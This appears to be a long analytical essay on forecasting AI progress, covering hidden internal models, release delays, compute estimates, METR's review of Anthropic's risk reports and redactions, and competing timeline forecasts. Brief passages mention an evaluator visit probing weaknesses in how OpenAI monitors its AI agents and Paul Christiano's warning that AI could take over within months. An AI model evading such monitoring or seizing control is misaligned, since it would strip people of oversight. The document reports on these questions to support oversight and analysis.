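Outsiders now have to estimate training compute from indirect evidence. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to work out how much power large data centres draw, which gives a loose upper bound on the computation inside. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for final training runs in 2024. If so, anyone who assumed that all of it went into those runs would have overestimated their compute by a factor of ten. Revenue is easier to track, and Todd points out that it pays for more compute, so it also gives some indication of how much hardware a company can afford next.

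### How long companies hold models back

Companies rarely say when they finished training a model, so the gap between training and release is known for only a few models. The dates for the three recent Anthropic models come from The Indian Express.

| Model | Training finished | Released | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version of Claude | spring 2022 | March 2023 | 9 to 12 months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | 7 months |
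| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | not by 5 November 2026 | over 3 months |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | August to September 2026 | not by 5 November 2026 | over 1 month |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | September to October 2026 | not by 5 November 2026 | unknown |

METR's report also covers a model from 2022 that Anthropic still hasn't released. After four years of progress, it is presumably far behind publicly available models, so unreleased models aren't always better than released ones.

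The version a company releases can also be weaker than the one it tested. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the test, found that the version OpenAI released four months later scored 53% at its medium setting. OpenAI had changed the model, and the early version had used far more computing power on each puzzle.

Insiders can have an advantage even when they use the same model as everyone else, because they can spend more on each task. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, says that AI companies run their models with "like 10,000x" more compute than ordinary users do. The figure is rough, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model on one problem, which few customers can afford.

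### Does a hidden lead make the public trend a lower bound?

The best AI model in existence, which may be secret, is at least as good as the best released one, so public results give a lower bound on current capabilities. People often argue that the public trend is therefore a lower bound on future capabilities too, but that depends on how the delay between developing and releasing models changes.

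Suppose a company's internal models improve at a steady rate *s*, and it releases each one after a delay *D*. The public then sees progress at a rate of

$$s\,(1 - D')$$

where *D′* is the number of months by which the delay grows each month. The table uses an internal rate of 15 index points a year, close to the recent trend in the ECI.

| Delay at the start of the year | Delay at the end | Public progress that year |
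|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 15 points |
| 2 months | 8 months | 7.5 points |
| 8 months | 2 months | 22.5 points |

A constant delay moves the line to the right without changing its slope, while a growing delay flattens it. In the second row, the public starts the year with models that are two months old and ends it with models that are eight months old, so it sees only six months of progress in twelve. In the last row, the delay shrinks and the public sees 18 months of progress, which looks like an acceleration even though the pace inside the company hasn't changed. The apparent acceleration can't last, because the delay can't fall below zero. Going from eight months to none would add ten points in total.

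A growing release delay could also hide a real acceleration. If internal progress across the industry had doubled to 30 points a year, but the delay grew by six months each year, the public index would still rise by only 15 points a year. This could reconcile METR's estimate for Anthropic with Epoch's nearly straight public line. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's internal index includes unreleased models and has still risen only slightly faster than the public one. A delay growing at that rate would also soon exceed a year, which would let a rival take the company's customers by releasing sooner.

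Even if the delay between internal and public models stays the same, it hides more progress as the pace rises. At the 131-day doubling time, a four-month delay means that the best internal time horizon is nearly twice the best public one. Chan and colleagues calculate that if progress became ten times as fast, what now takes a year would take about five weeks. A three-month delay would then hide about two and a half years of progress at today's pace. Outsiders would also notice the speedup three months late, which could matter a great deal in a takeoff, though it matters little for most technologies.

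The hidden lead gives the forecaster a margin of safety, but it doesn't make the extended public line a lower bound. If internal models are six months ahead of released ones and internal progress then stops, the line passes them after six months. If the rate of progress halves instead, the line passes them after a year. A long enough shortage of money or chips would therefore leave even the internal models below the line.

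Anthropic provides a rough test of how much the hidden models change the estimated pace of progress. Without the newest of them, the estimate was already about 1.7 times the old pace. Including the newest raises it to 1.9, a small increase next to METR's confidence interval. This counts against Wildeford's claim that progress is visibly accelerating only when the hidden models are included.

### Biases in what companies disclose

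Outsiders can reduce the problem by using figures that companies publish about themselves, but those figures have their own biases. One is that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes its 2025 trial, in which developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster.

Companies also choose what to publish. Suppose a company tracks ten independent indicators, and each has a one in twenty chance of showing a striking rise through noise alone. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A company that publishes only its most striking indicator would then often report an acceleration that isn't there. Outsiders can't rerun the tests on an unreleased model or see the other nine indicators.

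The direction of the bias depends on what a document is for. Claims of fast progress may attract investors to Anthropic's share sale, which ETV Bharat reports could be the largest ever. In a risk report, a company wants to show that its models are safe, so it has a reason to play down the same progress. METR reviewed the sections on automated research in two Anthropic risk reports in 2026 and found this kind of understatement in both.

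It published the first review in May. Anthropic had argued in its February report that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Because Opus 4.6 scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

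METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults with the survey:

- The most sceptical answer on offer was "Unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen it, and the result would have looked unanimous.
- The survey's title and opening told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The table with the key question asked about abilities "we don't expect to see".
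- Five people at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the others. METR saw only summaries of the exchanges, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.
- Anthropic then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question.

METR also objected to the structure of Anthropic's argument, which tried to rule out full automation even though AI could speed up research dramatically before then. For example, AI might do all the engineering and run and analyse every experiment while people still set the overall direction.

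Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a field of research. Evidence from public use exists only for released models. With an internal model, outsiders would have had little besides the survey. METR wrote that if it had only Anthropic's evidence to go on, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

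The second case is Anthropic's August report, whose public version put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. After seeing the private version and other internal data, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". So a forecaster who discounted every company claim as hype would have underestimated the acceleration even more.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

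METR's autumn assessment was meant to give the public an independent check, but it only partly did. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included a detailed description of the data METR had seen and, according to thezvi, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. The redactions also kept METR from giving its more detailed estimates of the acceleration.

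METR kept the right to publish its overall conclusions freely, to say that Anthropic had redacted material, and to say whether its findings depended on that material. According to a German translation of the report, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

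METR acknowledged that "the public has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal". METR didn't see everything either, because Anthropic turned down a small number of its requests for data and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. Publishing everything would have let other experts debate how to interpret the evidence, though it might not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

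Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, defended the redactions while accepting that they make METR's work harder to check. He said that what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive and that revealing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers that METR is worried about. He added that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

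The safety argument for withholding methods is strong, because if a new training technique is behind the acceleration, publishing it would help every rival. The argument is weaker for summary figures, such as how fast experiment compute has grown, although a competitor could use even those to decide where to spend its money. Both of McCandlish's reasons justify removing the same passages, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic withheld to protect the public and how much to protect its business.

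### Could a secret programme be years ahead?

Some people suspect a company or government already has AI that is years ahead of anything public. In the past, people have kept some technical secrets well and others badly.

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. In early 1942 he looked through foreign physics journals in a library in Voronezh to see how others had responded. He found no responses, and the leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. Flyorov concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge the Soviet Union to build a uranium bomb.

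He was right that a secret effort existed, but he couldn't tell from the missing papers how far it had got. The first nuclear reactor didn't run until that December. Soviet spies had already sent more specific information from London. The method also works only when silence is unusual. Fission researchers had been publishing often, so the sudden gap suggested that their work had become secret. Leading AI companies now routinely withhold their training methods, whether or not they have found anything important, so outsiders can infer very little from a missing paper.

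The British intelligence agency GCHQ kept its secret much better. In 1970 one of its staff, James Ellis, showed that two people could in principle exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Three academics in the United States independently invented essentially the same method in 1977. GCHQ did not reveal its earlier work until 1997, so for two decades hardly anyone knew that the agency had been about four years ahead.

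Cocks needed little more than pencil and paper. An AI researcher could likewise keep a clever idea secret, but training a leading model with it takes an enormous amount of hardware. Take a run of 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies bought in large numbers from 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a large run. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need

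$$\frac{10^{27}}{4\times10^{14}\times 90\times 86{,}400} \approx 320{,}000$$

of them. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 450 megawatts, as much as 375,000 American homes. The chips alone would cost around $10 billion. Newer chips would reduce the number and the power, but experiments would add to both.

In the figures from Genewein and colleagues, effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, so a secret programme two years ahead of today's leaders would need about 127 times their effective compute. It would have to get this from more hardware or better algorithms, and algorithms have been improving about threefold a year.

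| Secret programme's training compute | How much better its algorithms must be | Equivalent lead in algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the public leaders' | 13 times | 2.3 years |
| the same | 127 times | 4.4 years |
| a tenth | about 1,270 times | 6.5 years |

The first row would require several gigawatts, which would be very hard to hide from satellites, power companies and the few firms that make advanced chips. The last row would need only a modest data centre, but it would also need a larger lead in ideas than GCHQ had, in a field where thousands of well-funded people are looking for the same improvements and often change employers. Rivals have also copied secret methods quickly. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained it, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method with similar results four months later.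 OpenAI's lead was longer than four months, since news reports had described an early version in November 2023, but it was still little more than a year.

Large projects have stayed hidden before. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of the public learned of it only in August 1945. But wartime censorship protected it, and there were no satellites to photograph its factories. Chan and colleagues note that today's AI companies are investing more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. A separate secret project on a similar scale would leave far fewer chips for other buyers.

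Hardware reveals much less when the secret programme is inside a well-known company. The company's data centres are visible, but satellite images don't show whether the chips are serving customers or training a model the company will never release. A government could hide a programme in the same way by renting capacity from a large cloud provider.

METR's access is better evidence here. The internal models it described at Anthropic had finished training within the previous four months or so. At twice the old pace of progress, keeping a model private for four months gives it a lead that would once have taken about eight months, which is substantial but well short of years. METR might have missed a project Anthropic was determined to conceal, and it has published no comparable study of other companies. Still, Anthropic would have found it hard to keep a model several years ahead out of the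 interviews and the records of spending and computing power that METR examined.

### Evaluators and reporting laws

More outsiders could soon get this kind of access. In his September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that leading AI companies host evaluators from independent organisations, naming METR as a suitable one. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported giving them access similar to an employee's. McCandlish says that METR's study of the acceleration was separate from this plan and began earlier, but that it shows why evaluators are useful. METR also reports that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI, looking for weaknesses in how the company monitors its AI agents.

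Long access gives evaluators time to correct mistaken first impressions. METR changed its mind about bottlenecks so often that a team that left after three weeks might have published a different answer. An evaluator who stays all year could also see whether the pace was still rising, which no one can establish from a single visit.

But an evaluator inside a company can't show the public what the company won't release. The terms have improved a little. In the May review, Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. In November, METR was free to publish its conclusions but had to leave out much of the evidence. Evaluators also depend on an invitation, which a company that dislikes the findings may not renew. A partial remedy would be to let a second independent team read the unredacted report and say whether it agrees. The journalist Kelsey Piper has also suggested that Congress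 subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi endorses the idea. A subpoena would let lawmakers see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

Laws can compel disclosure from companies that would rather not invite outsiders in. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows largely the same approach. METR's guide for AI company staff covers both laws, an Illinois bill and the European Union's code of practice.

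Forecasters will learn little from these duties. They concern catastrophic risk, so a company can comply without saying how fast its models are improving. California also keeps the summaries confidential. Chan and colleagues find that existing rules either don't properly cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify which figures to report.

They propose standard reports to governments and independent auditors. These would include the share of research contributions that come from AI, how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient, and how spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. The spending breakdown would help settle how far a shortage of experiment compute limits the feedback loop, since Whitfill and Wu's public data were inconclusive on this question. METR had suggested in May that Anthropic track algorithmic efficiency and research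 spending because those might reveal a change earlier than a staff survey would.

The delay problem is easier to fix. With each new model, a company could publish the dates when it finished training the model and when staff began using it. Forecasters could then plot progress against the training date, so changes in the delay between training and release would no longer distort the trend. The dates would give rivals no technical help. But outsiders would still learn about each internal model only when it was released, and would learn nothing about models that a company never releases.

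## What the rival assumptions predict

Forecasters who agree that Anthropic's pace has doubled can still predict very different dates, depending on the pace they expect from here on.

### Three rates of progress

Suppose the best ECI score keeps rising by 15 points a year, close to its recent public rate. Or suppose the whole industry doubles its pace, as METR thinks Anthropic has, and gains a steady 30 points a year. A third possibility is that the rate starts at 30 and then doubles every year. The total gain after *t* years would then be

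$$\int_0^t 30\cdot 2^{s}\,ds = \frac{30}{\ln 2}\,(2^t-1)$$

| Time from now | Steady 15 a year | Steady 30 a year | 30 a year, doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 7.5 | 8 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 15 | 18 |
| 1 year | 15 | 30 | 43 |
| 2 years | 30 | 60 | 130 |

After three months, a steady rate of 30 points a year and the doubling rate give results 0.7 points apart. That gap is about eight days of progress at the steady rate, so releasing a model a week late could obscure it. After two years the gap is 70 points, and the doubling rate has produced as much progress as almost nine years at the old pace.

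To turn points into dates, a forecaster also has to guess how far away a milestone is. If AI could take over AI research at a score 60 points above today's best, it would get there in four years at 15 points a year, in two years at 30, and in 15 months at the doubling rate. If the milestone is really 120 points away, it would take eight years, four years and 23 months. Mistaking 120 points for 60 therefore makes the forecast four years too early at 15 points a year, but only eight months too early at the doubling rate. This is why people who expect acceleration can give a narrow range of dates without knowing much about the milestone's difficulty.

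### Cotra's calculation

Cotra published her calculation on 6 November 2026, the day after METR's report on Anthropic. She works at METR but had no part in the report and hadn't seen the unredacted version. Her argument has five steps:

1. Anthropic's overall progress is about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI.
2. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, along with training compute. If they account for the whole increase, they must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times.
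3. Researchers need both labour and experiment compute to find better algorithms. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, which is 4 to 9 times.
4. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the labour uplift has to be larger still, perhaps 10 times.
5. Better AI will raise the uplift further, which will produce better AI sooner. Extrapolated naively, this leads to superintelligence within a year.

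The first step depends on METR's estimate, and an error there grows as it passes through the next two. If algorithms supplied a share *s* of the old pace and overall progress is now *m* times as fast, algorithms must be improving

$$1 + \frac{m-1}{s}$$

times as fast as before. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if *m* were 1.3 or 3. The table sets *s* at one half, credits AI with the whole speed-up, and squares the result to get labour.

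| Overall pace | Speed-up in algorithms | Labour uplift at first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 2 times | 3 | 9 |
| 3 times | 5 | 25 |

METR's range for the pace therefore allows anything from a useful assistant to an enormous change in how research gets done.

The squaring in the third step comes from giving labour and experiment compute equal weight, and from assuming that experiment compute stayed on its earlier trend. If labour had only a third of the weight, a threefold speed-up in algorithms would need 27 times the labour. If Anthropic also gave its researchers more hardware for experiments, as Tadepalli argues, tripling both labour and experiment compute would be enough.

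A smaller uplift wouldn't necessarily mean a later date. If AI has doubled the pace of progress with only a fourfold uplift because labour matters more than Cotra assumes, the next fourfold increase in labour would also bring more progress than she expects. But if much of the speedup came from extra hardware, the next doubling would need more hardware too.

Cotra uses an uplift of 10 to mean that each researcher gets as much done as if they had ten days for every calendar day. This is more than a tenfold increase in staff would achieve, because a team of ten doesn't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one person. She thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. Her figure, which she calls very uncertain, is close to the twelvefold gain in the staff polls.

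The fourth step makes the fifth harder to defend. If the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the pace at two, it has to grow even faster for progress to accelerate further. A forecaster can accept the first four steps and still expect the pace to stay at two or fall back.

Even if the pace does keep rising, superintelligence within a year requires it to rise very quickly. The AI Futures Project has modelled a case in which AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. We can extend those two figures in more than one way:

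- If the pace keeps multiplying by the same factor every six months, it reaches 3.4 times the old pace after a year. That year would contain about 2.5 years of progress at the old pace.
- If the extra part (0.2 in May and 0.7 in November) keeps multiplying by the same factor, the pace reaches 9.6 times the old one. The year would contain about 4.1 years of old progress.

Two data points are too few to show which assumption is right. Under either assumption, AI would reach superintelligence within the year only if it had been a few years away at the old pace. If it had been further away, the acceleration would have to compound faster than these figures suggest. The subtitle of Cotra's post makes the conclusion conditional on the acceleration compounding, so the one-year figure is better read as a warning about what the evidence allows than as her best guess.

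Chan and colleagues rely on the same feedback loop but get later dates, because their model starts when AI does all the research. They cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. If full automation also came in mid-2028, progress in their model would become ten times as fast around the end of 2029.

### The AI Futures Project's November update

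Four days after Cotra's post, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts for the AI Futures Project. They expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development substantially. As a rough test, an AI meets this bar if a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They define that AI as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

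The AI Futures Project's forecasts have swung widely. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its earlier model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shortened the group's timelines slightly. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, then gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was around 2030. Three months later, both expected it in 2027.

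METR's report changed their views more than any other source. They started from its estimate that the pace of progress had doubled, credited about 80% of the increase to AI, and concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. They then tried several ways of estimating a date from the recent data.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend AI's research taste at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
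| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of an explosion | during 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line, with no further acceleration, still gives a date in 2027. The full model includes the feedback loop and gives a date five to seven months earlier, partly because it usually starts from a higher estimate of current AI's research taste. So most of the shift from 2029 or 2030 comes from a steeper line, and assuming further acceleration adds comparatively little. Someone who rejects the feedback loop but trusts the recent slope would still get a much earlier date than the group gave in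 August. But if the recent slope came from a temporary burst of progress, the straight-line date would also be later.

Some of the other methods could err in either direction. Staff may overstate their uplift, but uplift may also grow faster than exponentially. The uplift per ECI point gives December if the staff's reports are accurate, and July if AI did no meaningful research a year ago, because the whole speed-up would then have happened in less time. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in around a year, but only if a software intelligence explosion happens.

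The February date needs the most caution. To get it, Lifland and colleagues ran their model many times with different parameter values and kept only the runs in which AI's speed-up in November 2026 matched 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 4% of runs had reached a speed-up that large by then, so the date comes from the model's most extreme runs. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later, because the runs that reach 1.7 by November are usually growing faster than a rise from 1.2 in May would require.

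When a result is very unlikely under a model, the model may be wrong, the measurement may be wrong, or something unlikely may have happened. Someone who started with only the model's 4% should think the speed-up more likely than not only if the evidence is more than 24 times as likely with a real speed-up as without one. METR's report may be that strong, particularly alongside what Anthropic and OpenAI have said about their own research. But METR's range for overall progress extends down to 1.3, well below the figure the group used. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in their model and call that analysis highly preliminary.

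### Christiano, Mowshowitz and Naam

According to Mother Jones, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone or something overthrowing the government. He was speaking in a personal capacity. He has also warned that AI could take over within six to twelve months, and he wants companies to pause until they are much better at aligning and securing their models.

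Christiano's forecast isn't directly comparable with a date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, because a disaster requires both a dangerous ability and a failure to contain it, and it could happen before AI has automated research. "Reasonable chance" could also mean 5% or 30%, and either would make the disaster less likely than not. Mother Jones describes the six-month fear as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks, most of whom think they are more likely to be a few years away.

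The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project's timeline is slightly too fast. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

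Mowshowitz also thinks people should have changed their minds months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described a similar pace of progress. METR's report should move forecasters more if they had discounted those statements as marketing. Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project disagree less than their wording suggests. A forecaster at 45% would say "probably not in 2027" and one at 55% would say "probably in 2027", but both would prepare for the same events.

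These forecasters' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both rely heavily on METR's report, so an error in it would affect both forecasts. Cotra thanks Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments on her post. She is married to Christiano, which Mother Jones cites as an example of how small this community is.

Naam reaches the opposite conclusion using figures from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic hasn't released comparable detail. He argues that the length of research task OpenAI's models can reliably finish grew far more slowly between June and October than these forecasts imply, and that the gap is widening. METR studied only Anthropic. Naam and METR could both be right if Anthropic has moved ahead of its rivals, or if progress on well-specified tasks has sped up much more than progress on ordinary research work. In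 the second case, the straight line through research taste would be the wrong one to extend, because a Superhuman AI Researcher also has to do ordinary research work.

### Expert panels and Metaculus

Larger groups of forecasters give much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Forecasts on Metaculus in July gave earlier dates for two other definitions of AGI.

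| Forecast | Made in 2026 | Milestone | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November | Superhuman AI Researcher | no deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | November | all white-collar work | no deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | November | Superhuman AI Researcher | no slowdown | below 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus | July | "weakly general AI" | none | August 2028 |
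| Metaculus | July | "first general AI system" | none | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters | April to May | AGI | AGI before 2100 | 2047 |
| Expert panel | April to May | AGI | AGI before 2100 | 2050 |

Different definitions explain a good part of the spread. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, even though they come from much the same community on the same day. The weaker milestone includes tests such as learning an old video game from limited play, while the stronger one includes assembling a model car from instructions, so slow progress in robotics could delay it by years. Answers also depend heavily on wording. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for automating every occupation. Those abilities are nearly the same, so at least one of the answers can't reflect a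 considered view of how fast AI is improving.

The date of a survey matters more than usual in 2026. The expert panel answered about six months before METR published its report, and the Metaculus dates also predate it. Lifland's median moved by about three years between August and November. If the expert panel's median had moved as far, it would still be 2047. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that experts had underestimated it too. That is a reason to expect both groups' next dates to be earlier, but it doesn't establish how much earlier.

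Conditions can also make forecasters who agree appear to disagree. Suppose two forecasters both see a 60% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody slows down. One reports that figure. The other also sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that pushes the milestone past 2027, and reports an overall chance of 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. They agree about the technology, but only the first appears to expect the milestone in 2027. The expert panel's condition works in the other direction. If there is a 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, the chance that it has arrived doesn't pass 50% until after 2050.

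It is hard to estimate how likely the "no slowdown" condition is to hold. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that people who predicted AI's technical progress well have a worse record on politics, which increasingly decides what happens with AI. Extending a line on a logarithmic chart doesn't help predict whether governments will agree to a pause. The forecasts may also affect the outcome, since Christiano and the AI Futures Project publish them partly to persuade companies to slow down. If companies do slow down for that reason, the 2027 forecast will go untested.

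Even after these allowances, the forecasts differ greatly on speed. The AI Futures Project's milestone of automating all white-collar work requires an AI that beats top experts, a higher standard than the expert panel's 90th-percentile professional. Both milestones mainly concern non-physical work. Yet the project gives roughly even odds of reaching the harder one before 2028, more than twenty years before the panel's median date for the easier one.

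An expert could forecast AGI in 2050 because they expect the trend to flatten, or because they think today's AI is much further from doing every professional job than its test scores suggest. At 15 ECI points a year, AI would gain about 360 points by 2050, or 18 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. At a steady 30 points a year, it would gain those 360 points by late 2038. If the rate started at 30 and doubled every year, it would gain them by early 2030, though the index would then be rising by about 280 points a year. An expert who thinks AGI is 360 points away should therefore still expect it around 2030 if the feedback loop can sustain that doubling.
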